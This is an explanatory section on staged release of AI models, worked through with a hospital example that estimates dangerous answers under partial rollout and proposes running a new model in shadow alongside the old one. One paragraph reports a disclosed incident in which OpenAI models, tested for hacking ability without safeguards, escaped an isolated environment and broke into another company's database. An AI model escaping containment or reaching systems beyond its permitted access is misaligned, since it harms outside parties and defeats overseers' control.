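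### Staged release and its cost

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few people first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI said it might add an early trial with volunteers before some releases. It also promised to block a release over bad behaviour even when measures such as A/B tests looked good. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release.

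The benefit depends on how quickly someone can notice a fault and withdraw the model. Suppose the hospital's new model gives a dangerous answer to one question in 1,000. Its doctors ask about 1,900 a week.

| | All doctors have the model | 5% of doctors have it |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first dangerous answer | about 4 days | about 10 weeks |
| Further dangerous answers if withdrawal takes two weeks | about 4 | about 0.2 |

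Staged release reduces the number of dangerous answers the model gives before the hospital reacts, but it doesn't prevent the first one. It also slows the collection of evidence, so a month without incident among 5% of the doctors would prove very little. The first users need to resemble the later ones, because volunteers who like new technology may check the model's answers more carefully than a tired doctor on a night shift.

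Restricting access to a model also doesn't guarantee that only its testers bear the risk. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models without their usual safeguards escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database at another company, Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this to a plane on a test flight falling on people who weren't on board.

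The hospital can start more safely by running the new model alongside the old one for a few weeks, recording both answers to every question and showing doctors only the old model's. Pharmacists can then review the questions on which the two disagree, along with a random sample of the rest. This tests the new model on current questions, but it can't show whether doctors would trust a confident wrong answer, or stop looking up doses themselves once the model had been right for a month. The hospital can learn that only by letting doctors act on the model's answers, which puts patients at some risk.
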